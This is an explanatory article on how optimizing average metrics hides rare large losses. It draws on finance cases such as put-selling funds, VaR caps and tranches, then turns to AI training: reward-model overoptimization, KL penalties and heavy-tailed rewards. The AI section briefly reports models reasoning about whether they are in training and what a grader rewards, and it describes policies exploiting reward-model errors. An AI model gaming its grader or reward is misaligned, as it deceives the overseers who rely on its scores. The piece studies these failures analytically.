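# Hidden Tail Risk in Systems That Optimize Average Metrics

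## How can a good average hide a large rare loss?

Hidden tail risk is the possibility of a rare, very large loss that leaves little or no trace in a system's ordinary results. It matters most where people judge a system by its average. An investment fund, a lending model or an AI model can have good averages for years while depending on some condition that has so far held, and the average alone doesn't show what happens when that condition fails. Much of the vocabulary comes from finance, which has long experience of the problem and the clearest mathematics for it.

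An optimizer is any process that selects actions, models or policies because they score well on a measure. It may be a person, an algorithm or the training run of a neural network. Often the measure is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The coach is the optimizer, height is the proxy, and winning games is the outcome the coach cares about.

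A system has an exposure when its results depend on some condition in the world, whether or not that condition has occurred yet. A ski resort is exposed to warm winters even after twenty cold ones. A regime is a period or setting in which the relations between inputs, actions and outcomes stay roughly stable. A regime shift is a change in those relations, as opposed to ordinary variation within them. Mexico was in one regime for the more than twenty years that it held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar. The regime shifted in 1976, when Mexico let the peso float and it fell 46 percent.

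While the peso was pegged to the dollar, Mexican bank deposits paid noticeably more interest than American ones. Anyone who moved dollars into pesos collected the difference year after year, with no loss on record. Economists call this a peso problem. Evans, in *Peso Problems*, defines it as a situation in which the potential for discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks affects what people in the market rationally expect. On that reading, the extra interest compensated depositors for the risk of a loss that had not yet happened.

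### Two policies

Suppose policy A earns 2 in every calm period and loses 60 in any period when the regime shifts, while policy B always earns 1. If the chance of a shift is 2 percent per period, A's true mean is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 60 = 0.76, so B is better on average as well as safer.

Suppose someone must choose between A and B from a record of 34 periods. The chance that the record contains no shift is 0.98 to the power 34, or about one half. In that case, A averages 2 and looks twice as good as B. Otherwise, A has lost 60 at least once, and a single loss lowers its average to 0.18. The measured average is never close to 0.76. An optimizer that picks the policy with the better record therefore picks the worse policy about half the time, even though its arithmetic is correct. With a record of only ten periods, it picks the worse policy about four times in five.

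### What the usual risk measures pick up

Investors know that averages can mislead, and they use other measures to correct for this. The most common is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that averages 8 percent when government bills pay 3, with a standard deviation of 10, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* calls it the industry standard for risk-adjusted return and warns that it can mislead people who misuse or manipulate it. Policy A's ratio can mislead without any manipulation, because its returns do not vary at all in a record without a shift. If we add the same small amount of noise to both policies and set the risk-free rate at zero, A's Sharpe ratio is twice B's.

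Value-at-Risk, or VaR, measures the bad end of the distribution directly, as the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. If a portfolio's weekly VaR at 5 percent is 100 euros, it should lose more than 100 euros in at most about one week in twenty. VaR does not measure how much more. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the chosen set of worst cases. Expected shortfall is the average loss in that set.

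The gap between the two can be very wide. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, compare two portfolios worth 1,000 euros each, both with a 5 percent VaR of 100. One loses exactly 100 in all its worst cases. The other loses anything from 100 up to some arbitrarily large sum. They also point out that a portfolio which sells protection, earning small amounts nearly always and losing heavily once in a while, has a *negative* 5 percent VaR whenever the insured event is less likely than 5 percent. Policy A is a portfolio of this kind:

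| Measure | A, true values | A, from a record with no shift | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per period | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% VaR (a negative loss is a gain) | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 5% expected shortfall | 22.8 | −2 | −1 |

A looks safer than B under VaR, even when the true probabilities are known. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5 percent of periods, corrects this. For A, that 5 percent is made up of the 2 percent of periods with shifts, which lose 60 each, and 3 percent that are calm and gain 2 each, so the average loss is (0.02 × 60 − 0.03 × 2) / 0.05 = 22.8. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its market-risk rules to capture "tail risk", the risk of rare outcomes much worse than the typical one.

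But half the time people see only the middle column, where expected shortfall does no better than VaR because no formula can average losses that are missing from the data. Acerbi and colleagues accept that many of the warnings about estimating VaR also apply to expected shortfall, the measure they prefer.

### Capital Decimation Partners

A put option is a contract that pays its holder if a price falls below a stated level, the strike, on or before a stated date. People buy puts as insurance. On the blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton gives an example from when the S&P 500 index of American shares stood near 1,250. For about $750, an investor could buy a put that paid $100 for each point the index finished below 1,150. The seller kept the $750 if the index stayed above that level, but owed $15,000 if it finished at 1,000.

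*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes an imaginary fund that only sold such puts. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, started the fund with $10 million and simulated its trades using real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Each month it sold puts on the S&P 500 that expired within three months and had strikes about 7 percent below the index. The exchange's margin rules, which require sellers to post collateral to guarantee payment, determined the number of contracts. Lo named the fund Capital Decimation Partners and presented its results before disclosing the strategy.

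The fund averaged 3.7 percent a month against 1.4 for the index, and its total return over the eight years was 2,721 percent against 367. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94 against 0.98. Its worst months were August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, when it lost 18.3 and then 16.2 percent. It lost nearly a third of its value over the two months, while the index fell about 14 percent. It then gained 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, and finished 1998 up 87.3 percent. The crash was a mild case of the event that would eventually destroy the fund, but an investor could easily have read the episode as evidence that the fund was resilient. Hamilton explains that anyone who follows this strategy long enough meets a market move that wipes out the capital behind the margin, so the long-run return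 is −100 percent.

Selling insurance can still be reasonable. Hamilton allows that some strategies of this type might beat the market on average indefinitely, though at much higher risk. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers take on exactly this sort of risk for a living, but they first study the loss profile and set their reserves to match. The imaginary fund's Sharpe ratio is misleading because it counts premiums as performance before most of the claims have come in.

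Seeing every position a fund holds may not reveal the risk either. Lo describes a second fund that never sells an option. In one of its 500 stocks, it holds 7,057 shares when the price is $40 and 33,013 when the price has slipped to $36.50, then sells again as the price recovers. Together, these trades reproduce the payoff of having sold a put with a strike of $25, but a casual reader would see only a manager who buys on dips.

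A real example is LJM, a Chicago firm that sold options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts. It told investors that the worst daily loss for its flagship mutual fund would be about 20 percent. The *Complaint* (2021) filed by the SEC, the US securities regulator, alleges that LJM got this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9 percent, and rounding up. The firm's own stress tests (estimates of losses in specified bad scenarios) pointed to larger losses than that on nearly every trading day from late 2016, and many times to losses near or above 100 percent. The LJM funds lost about 80 percent of their value, more than $1 billion, over two days in February 2018. The CFTC, which regulates derivatives, dates the collapse to 5 and 6 February, when an index of expected market volatility jumped by over 20 points. The SEC (2025) announced that the defendants accepted final judgments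 in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations.

### How much data would be enough?

An eight-year record is too short to estimate the probability of a rare event precisely, and Lo's calculation shows that doing so can take centuries of data. Suppose an event has probability *p* of happening in any year, and an analyst estimates *p* from how often it happened in *T* years. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*. If *p* is 5 percent, a standard error of one percentage point requires *T* = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 years. Even then, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 7 percent. The formula also assumes that *p* stayed the same for all 475 years, which is unrealistic for a financial market.

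A related rule covers the common case in which the bad event has never happened. If its probability is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the event's probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this "rule of three", for *n* above 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

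After 34 clean periods under policy A, the probability of a shift could still be as high as 8.8 percent. A beats B only if that probability is below 1 in 62, about 1.6 percent, and lowering the upper bound that far would take about 186 clean periods. Methods that forecast rare failures from ordinary results try to use less data.

### Three reasons for a loss to be missing

The rule of three assumes independent trials under constant conditions. Whether that assumption holds depends on why the loss is missing from the record.

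Sometimes the loss is a rare event under stable conditions. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients on the drug. If none of them had a liver problem, the investigators could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. That inference is reasonable because one patient's liver does not affect another's, and the drug presumably acts on next year's patients much as it acts on this year's. In such cases more data helps, and collecting it mostly takes money and time.

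A loss that depends on a regime absent from the data is much harder to deal with. Twenty years of a pegged peso is 240 months without a devaluation, which gives an upper bound of 1.25 percent a month by the rule of three. Switching to daily data would give about 5,000 trading days and a far smaller bound for each day, though nothing about Mexico would have changed. All those days come from one period in which the government was willing and able to hold the peg, so they carry very little information about how long that would last. Policy A is easier because its shifts occur at a fixed rate of 2 percent, and a patient observer would eventually see some.

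Some losses strike many units at once. In the summer of 1998, hedge funds with apparently unrelated strategies fell at the same time, which Lo calls phase-locking, a term from physics. In his model, each fund has its own independent noise, plus a shock common to all funds that occurs with probability 0.001 per period. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of the noise, the correlation between two market-neutral funds measured over all periods is 0.0099, which no ordinary risk report would flag. In a period when the shock hits, the correlation is about 0.91.

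Common shocks also make it easy to overcount the evidence. If a thousand copies of policy A run side by side through the same 34 calm periods, they produce 34,000 results without a loss. But a shift has had only 34 chances to occur, because all the copies face the same conditions. The upper bound from the rule of three is therefore still 8.8 percent, not the 0.009 percent or so that comes from treating the results as independent. When the shift comes, the loss will be 60,000.

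### A wrong model and a selected exposure

How a system came to be exposed to a rare loss matters a good deal. Imagine a delivery company that estimates journey times from data gathered in a dry summer. When the first snow falls, the estimates are too short, simply because the model is being used in conditions its data didn't cover. Nobody chose the model because of its exposure to snow, and a model that coped with snow would have scored just as well in July.

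Policy A, by contrast, gets its extra point in each calm period by accepting exposure to the loss of 60. An optimizer that ranks policies by their calm-period average picks A because of that extra point, and so selects for the exposure. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the system would have scored worse in the old regime without the exposure. The delivery model would not have scored worse, whereas Capital Decimation Partners would have had almost no returns.

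Writers on AI make a similar distinction when they discuss Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits an earlier taxonomy of the law with separating benign drift in a proxy from optimization that exploits the gap between proxy and goal. Optimization can do this without any intention. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct. Training can make a model wordier, and so can keeping the wordiest of several answers, and neither process requires any understanding of the scorer's defect. The paper adds that a proxy may be badly off before conditions change, so a change in conditions is only one way that optimizing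 a proxy goes wrong.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy-distinguishing" shift, in which situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal are rare in training and more common in deployment. If such situations never came up in training, a system pursuing the proxy would score about as well as one pursuing the true goal. Selecting on the score would then neither favour the exposure, as it does with policy A, nor remove it.

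The delivery company can collect winter data and refit its model. Refitting helps less when an optimizer selected the exposure because it raised the score. If the optimizer runs again with the same score on calm data, the exposure will still raise the score, and the optimizer may select it again. A harder search may well find more of it. The SEC alleges that something similar happened at LJM, where the managers deliberately took riskier positions in late 2017 and early 2018 to reach their target returns. It is easy to check whether an options fund's returns depended on such an exposure, because premiums appear in its accounts as income. A lending model or a neural network has no such accounts, so someone would have to build a version without the exposure and compare the two.

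## Why do optimizers take on hidden risk?

In the examples so far, the exposure was ready-made. Policy A was one of two options, and Lo designed Capital Decimation Partners as a demonstration. An optimizer with more freedom can arrive at the same kind of exposure by itself. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that a fund whose manager has no skill gets the highest possible Sharpe ratio from regular, modest profits and an occasional crash.

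### The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio

Suppose the market can end the period in one of several states, such as a boom or a crash, and traders can buy a claim on each state that pays $1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. State *i* has a true probability *p*ᵢ. It also has a risk-neutral probability *q*ᵢ, which is the price of its $1 claim, adjusted for interest so that the prices of all the claims add up to one. If a claim on a crash costs 10 cents after this adjustment, *q* for the crash is 0.10, even if everyone agrees that the true probability is 0.05. People pay more than the odds justify because a dollar is worth more to them when their other assets have lost value. The ratio *q*/*p* therefore measures how expensive a claim is relative to its chance of paying, and anyone who sells the expensive claims earns a premium on average.

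Let *x*ᵢ be the fund's excess return in state *i*, meaning its return above the risk-free rate. Borrowing to enlarge every position multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. We can therefore fix the mean excess return at any positive value *m*, which gives Σ*p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *m*. An excess return also has to cost nothing, because the manager can borrow the purchase price at the risk-free rate, so Σ*q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = 0. With the mean fixed, the highest Sharpe ratio belongs to the payoff with the smallest variance, and that is the payoff with the smallest Σ*p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ². The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that it has the form *x*ᵢ = *λ* − *g* *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, where *λ* and *g* are constants. Multiplying by *p*ᵢ and summing over the states gives *m* = *λ* − *g*. Multiplying by *q*ᵢ and summing gives 0 = *λ* − *g* Σ*q*ᵢ²/*p*ᵢ. Solving these two equations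 gives

*x*ᵢ = *m* + *g*(1 − *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), with *g* = *m* / (Σ*q*ᵢ²/*p*ᵢ − 1).

The variance is *gm*, so the square of the highest Sharpe ratio is *m*²/*gm*, or Σ*q*ᵢ²/*p*ᵢ − 1. The fund earns less than its mean wherever *q* exceeds *p*, and the shortfall grows with *q*/*p*. Claims that pay out in a crash usually have the highest price relative to their probability, so the fund's biggest loss comes in a crash.

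A hypothetical market has three states. A boom has a true probability of 0.30 and a risk-neutral probability of 0.24. An ordinary period has probabilities of 0.65 and 0.66, and a crash has 0.05 and 0.10. If *m* is 1 percent, the sum of *q*²/*p* is 1.062 and *g* is about 16.1 percent. In a crash, *q*/*p* is 2, so the fund returns 1 + 16.1 × (1 − 2), or −15.1 percent. It returns 4.2 percent in a boom and 0.75 percent in an ordinary period. Its true Sharpe ratio is about 0.25, but a record without a crash has a mean return of 1.85 percent and a standard deviation of 1.61 percent, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.15.

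Two other funds with the same 1 percent mean are useful comparisons for this one. The first has no exposure to a crash. The second has steady gains and is what an optimizer would build if it set the probability of a crash to zero because the record contained no crashes.

| Fund | Boom | Ordinary | Crash | True Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio in a crash-free record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest true Sharpe ratio | 4.2% | 0.75% | −15.1% | 0.25 | 1.15 |
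| Steady gains | 2% | 2% | −18% | 0.23 | unlimited |
| No crash exposure | 15.7% | −5.7% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The steady fund is like policy A. Its crash loss is larger than that of the fund with the highest true Sharpe ratio, but until the crash no fund can beat its record, because its returns don't vary. A manager who avoids all crash exposure loses more than half of the true Sharpe ratio and about nine-tenths of the apparent one.

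None of these funds is a fraud, but an investor who pays for a ratio of 1.15 is getting 0.25.

Goetzmann and colleagues also ran the calculation for a stock index with an expected return of 15 percent a year, volatility of 15 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent. The index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63, and the best possible payoff has a ratio of 0.75. A manager can reach 0.74 with ordinary options by selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12 percent below the index and 0.77 calls with a strike 12 percent above it for each unit of the index held. (A call pays if the price rises above the strike.) The true improvement is therefore modest, and the spectacular figures appear only in short records.

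Selling calls raises the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts unusually good returns as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary fund whose analysts always knew which companies in each industry would beat the others. The fund would have gained 64 percent a year on average from 1981 to 1999, and at least 46 percent in every year, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26. If it had thrown away all returns above 46 percent each year, the ratio would have been infinite.

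One real case is Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. According to a Wall Street Journal account, officials of the Art Institute of Chicago recalled hearing that the fund could guarantee 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, and would lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30 percent. The fund seems to have achieved its high Sharpe ratio partly by selling puts on US stock indices. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

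### Limits on how often, but not how much

An obvious response is to cap the risk directly, as many banks do with VaR. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives how an investor should behave under such a cap. The investor is risk-averse in the usual way and wants to do as well as possible by a chosen date. The cap limits the chance of ending below a certain floor to at most *α*, say 1 percent.

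In good states, the investor's best plan is much like the plan without a cap. In a middle band of states, where wealth would otherwise end somewhat below the floor, the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly on it. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly *α*, the investor buys no protection. The cap limits how often wealth ends below the floor but not how far below, so the cheapest way to comply is to use the whole allowance on the states where protection costs most. Paying for protection in the middle band also leaves less money in the worst states than the investor would have had with no cap. For standard preferences, Basak and Shapiro prove that the average loss in those states is larger under the cap.

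In the numerical examples, the extra loss is small, between 1 and 10 percent. The difference is larger when the VaR cap is compared with a cap on the expected size of losses below the floor, which keeps the investor partly protected even in the worst states. Losses in those states are often two to ten times as large under the VaR cap, and sixteen times as large in the most extreme example.

Under a rule that a fund may lose money in at most 5 percent of periods, the fund in the table that loses 18 percent in a crash passes, but the one that loses nothing in a crash fails because it loses 5.7 percent in ordinary periods.

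Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* drops that assumption and finds that the risk of jumps pushes the investor towards insuring all the states, which eases the problem. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps will breach the cap.

Model errors are especially harmful when someone has optimized against VaR. Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, considers an investor who builds the portfolio with the lowest VaR according to some model. Under weak conditions, even a tiny error in the model can make the true VaR much higher than the calculated one. This happens because the optimal portfolio's losses jump suddenly at exactly the probability where VaR stops counting them, so a small shift in the probabilities makes VaR include the large losses. Minimizing expected shortfall does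 not have this defect under similar conditions.

### Bonds that default at the worst time

A credit rating grades a bond by its probability of default or its expected loss, but does not indicate the state of the economy when the default happens. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) ask which bond a seller could supply most cheaply to a buyer who looks only at the rating.

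In the invented market, ignoring interest, suppose that two bonds each promise $1 and each default 5 percent of the time, paying nothing. If a bond's defaults are unrelated to the economy, it is worth 95 cents. If it defaults in every crash and at no other time, it is equivalent to a claim on $1 in a boom, which costs 24 cents, plus a claim on $1 in an ordinary period, which costs 66 cents, so it is worth 90 cents. Both bonds deserve the same rating, and a seller who gets 95 cents for the crash-prone one gains 5 cents. Coval and colleagues prove that, for any given probability of default, the cheapest bond to supply pays nothing in the worst states, whose probabilities add up to the probability of default, and pays in full in all other states.

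Banks created something close to this by pooling many bonds or loans and dividing the income into slices called tranches. The senior tranche loses money only after the junior tranches have lost everything. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so a senior tranche fails only when a bad economy makes many borrowers default together. Although diversification usually reduces risk, adding more bonds to the pool while adjusting the tranche to keep the same rating makes the tranche worth less, because its losses become more concentrated in the worst economic conditions.

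Coval and colleagues compared tranches linked to the debt of 125 American companies with S&P 500 options that carried similar economic risk, using prices from September 2004 to September 2007. They estimate that a buyer of an AAA tranche, the highest rating, could have earned four to five times the yield spread by taking comparable risks in the options market. The senior tranches paid about as much as ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating. The estimate depends on a pricing model, but it held up under several versions. The senior tranches still looked significantly overpriced even when the calculation excluded any five-year fall in the index of more than 60 percent.

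The banks that made these securities could also underestimate their risk. Wang quotes an account of UBS, where the group responsible noticed in 2006 that the bank's risk systems treated AAA securities as essentially riskless although they paid a premium, and decided to keep them instead of selling them. Between February 2006 and September 2007, UBS increased its investment in such securities more than tenfold.

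### Copying a skilled manager's record

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that investors will find it hard to screen out these strategies by watching managers for longer or paying them differently, because a manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one.

Suppose that a skilled manager beats the risk-free rate by 10 percent every year. An unskilled manager with $100 can take a bet with zero expected gain that wins $10 with probability 10/11 and loses the entire $100 with probability 1/11. By staking the whole fund on such a bet each year, the unskilled manager has a (10/11)⁵, or about 62 percent, chance of winning five years in a row and matching the skilled manager's record. Lower returns are easier to copy. At 4 percent a year, the chance is 82 percent.

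Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on the basis of their returns alone. Substantial gaming remains possible even if investors postpone bonuses, claw them back after a loss or impose outright penalties. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), they add that forcing managers to invest their own money in the fund does not entirely solve the problem either. They think transparency about both positions and strategies would help. Lo's fund that traded only shares illustrates why transparency about positions alone may not be enough.

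### Choosing the best of many

With enough candidates to choose from, an optimizer can find one that scores well by chance, without designing anything. Lo imagines a group of unskilled funds, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, whose measured ratios vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of five will have a measured ratio of 1.16, and the best of thirty will have 2.04. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse: each estimate may be right on average, but the highest tends to be too high because it is the highest partly by luck.

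The curse alone favours luck of any kind, not tail exposure in particular. A fund that was merely lucky goes back to being mediocre. The danger is greater when the luck was in avoiding a rare loss.

Suppose an investor compares policy B with several copies of policy A over 34 periods, and regime shifts hit each copy independently. With one copy, the chance that A has a clean record and beats B is about one half. The chance that at least one copy has a clean record is 97 percent with five copies and 99.9 percent with ten. Comparing more copies therefore makes the wrong choice almost certain. If every copy faces the same shifts at the same time, the chance stays at one half regardless of the number of copies.

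Some of this selection happens before investors see any data. Lo points out that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have shut down. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) cites an estimate that including defunct funds lowers the average return by 4.4 percentage points a year for 1996 to 2003.

### When does optimization favour a harmful exposure?

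For policies A and B we can answer this exactly. Suppose that an exposure adds *a* to the score in each calm period and subtracts *L* in any period when the regime shifts. The true probability of a shift is *p*, but the proxy gives it a weight *w*. In a track record, *w* is simply the share of periods that contained a shift, which is often zero. The exposure raises the score if (1 − *w*)*a* is greater than *wL*, or in other words if *w* is below *a*/(*a* + *L*). By the same reasoning, it lowers the true average if *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *L*). So an optimizer selects an exposure that does harm on average when

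*w* < *a*/(*a* + *L*) < *p*.

For A compared with B, *a* is 1 and *L* is 61, which gives the same threshold as before, about 1.6 percent, just below the true probability of 2 percent. A can have the better average even when the record includes some of the tail. With one shift in 100 periods, for example, *w* is 1 percent, and A averages 1.38 against B's 1.

For optimization to favour a hidden risk, the exposure must therefore improve the proxy in calm conditions, and the tail must be missing from the proxy or have too little weight in it. If *a* is zero or negative, optimization won't favour the exposure at any weight, though the system might still have it by accident, as the delivery company's model did with snow. If *w* equals *p*, the optimizer takes the exposure only when the calm-period gains outweigh the expected loss.

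A metric can underweight the tail even when the probabilities are right. A VaR cap counts a ruinous loss the same as a slight breach of the floor, and a rating counts a default in a depression the same as a default in a boom. The Sharpe ratio underweights the tail more subtly, since a crash does raise the standard deviation. But variance grows with the square of a loss, and the harm to a typical investor grows faster than that. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio usually leaves such an investor worse off in very bad outcomes than the portfolio the investor would have chosen.

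### Does anyone have to intend it?

Some managers have a reason to take on hidden risk deliberately, because their bonuses reward gains without penalizing losses. Chondrogiannis and colleagues (2022) show in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* how sudden price jumps can set the interests of managers with such bonuses against those of their investors.

But the inequality above does not depend on intention. Suppose that 100 managers choose between policies A and B by tossing a coin, without knowing how the two differ. After ten periods, an investor keeps only the managers with the better records. If all the managers face the same shifts, there is about a four in five chance that no shift has occurred, in which case every remaining manager is running policy A and carries its hidden risk, though nobody chose that risk deliberately. The remaining managers may believe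 they are skilled, and the investor has only moved money to those with better results. The outcome would be the same if an algorithm made the selection.

Hedge funds may have taken on hidden tail risk on a large scale. Jurek and Stafford find that simple strategies of selling index puts closely match the pre-fee returns of broad hedge-fund indices from 1996 to 2010. The indices had Sharpe ratios about three times that of the S&P 500. A fund can have this exposure without selling puts. Merger arbitrage, for example, is a bet that announced takeovers will go through, and takeovers fail more often when the stock market is falling.

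The exposure also raises the return investors needed to compensate them for their risk. Standard models put that return at 0 to 3 percent a year above the risk-free rate, and by that standard hedge-fund investors did very well. Taking the exposure into account, Jurek and Stafford estimate that an endowment with large hedge-fund holdings needed 6.9 to 8.7 percent. By that estimate, the endowment fell short by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points a year, although the shortfall is not statistically reliable.

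Goetzmann and colleagues make a related conjecture about whole markets. A market with steady gains and rare collapses will have an attractive Sharpe ratio and may draw in more money because of it. If such markets disappear after a collapse, every one that still exists will have an excellent record.

Intention matters little for the remedy either, since firing a dishonest manager achieves little if the investor picks the replacement by the same ratio.

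### A measure that is harder to game

Replacing the ratio would be better. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll et al., 2007) shows that, under certain conditions, a manipulation-proof measure exists and resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's return history. A utility function converts an amount of wealth into its value to the person who has it. With a power function suited to a cautious investor, each further dollar lost lowers the score by more than the last. A simple example is −1/*W*², where *W* is the value of the fund at the end of a period for each dollar that a risk-free investment would have been worth. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, the score falls from −1 to −4, and if *W* falls to 0.1, the score falls to −100.

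The steady fund gains 2 percent in calm periods and loses 18 percent in a crash. Under this function, its average score at the true frequencies equals that of a guaranteed gain of 0.6 percent per period. If the manager triples every position, the fund gains 6 percent in calm periods and loses 54 percent in a crash. The Sharpe ratio is still 0.23, because leverage does not affect it. But the average score falls to that of a guaranteed loss of 3.9 percent per period, so the investor would be better off in government bills.

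Scoring each period separately and then averaging the scores also prevents a trick that works on the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues show that a manager whose average excess return is negative partway through a measurement period can raise the ratio most by borrowing heavily for the rest of it. With separate scores, earlier results don't affect which bet is best next.

Like expected shortfall, though, the measure misses any crash that isn't in the return history. Without a crash on record, the original fund scores the same as a certain gain of 2 percent and the tripled fund the same as a certain gain of 6 percent, so the more dangerous fund ranks higher. Someone has to add the missing crash from another source, such as the fund's positions or a hypothetical scenario.

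## How does this arise in trained AI models?

To train a neural network, a program runs it on a batch of examples, computes an average score, adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the network on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind that it hasn't seen.

A network can achieve a good average score in training and still behave badly elsewhere. The score may contain errors that lead training to reinforce bad behaviour, or it may rate several behaviours equally, so that which one the network learns depends on chance. The network may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

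### Errors in the reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of sample answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward *U* is a proxy for an answer's true value *V*, and equals *V* plus an error *X*.

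*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. Regressional failure is the optimizer's curse, which arises because the highest scores are partly error. Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Causal failure happens when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind. Adversarial failure involves other agents with their own aims, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

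Several of these failures can occur in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rewarding of long answers as a possible example of causal failure, since length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. The paper considered the models of its time too weak for adversarial failure, but that has changed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) cites recent reports of models reasoning about whether they are in training and what a grader would probably reward.

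The usual protection is to keep the new model close to the original one. Developers subtract a penalty in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model *P* and the original model *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *x* and the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the new model often gives answers that the original almost never gave. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small as long as the chatbot's answers stay ordinary.

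*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of the reward exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, there is a model with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

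Suppose the original model's answers have an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new model gives these extreme answers with probability 1/√*t* and otherwise answers as before. Each extreme answer adds at least *t* to the reward, so the expected reward rises by about √*t* or more. When a model moves probability *α* onto answers that had a much smaller probability *q*, the divergence is approximately *α* ln(*α*/*q*). Here *α* is 1/√*t* and *q* is 1/*t*², so the divergence is about 1.5 ln(*t*)/√*t*, which goes to zero as *t* grows.

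| *t* | Extreme answers, original model | Extreme answers, new model | Rise in expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise at that divergence if rewards are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.07 |

The last column is for a normally distributed reward, which has a light tail, with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting the whole distribution raises the mean by *m* with the smallest possible divergence, *m*²/2 nats, so a small divergence allows only a small rise.

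In the heavy-tailed case, the model's behaviour looks almost unchanged. Someone who read 500 answers from the model in the middle row would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no extreme ones. Unlike the options fund, which earned its score in calm months and had its losses in the tail, this model gets its score from the tail, through rare answers that the reward model hugely overrates. Training selects for these answers because they raise the model's score.

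If true value has a light tail, its average can barely change at such a small divergence from the original model, so the extreme answers may be worthless rather than harmful. But the theorem also applies to harm, so if the original model's possible harms have a heavy tail, a model very close to it can do a great deal of expected harm.

The proof also shows only that such models exist, and not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty on divergence, reward and divergence will more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for true value to grow too. They worry more about developers capping the divergence. Under a cap, once a chatbot gets most of its reward from rare extreme answers, it can gain more by making those answers more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

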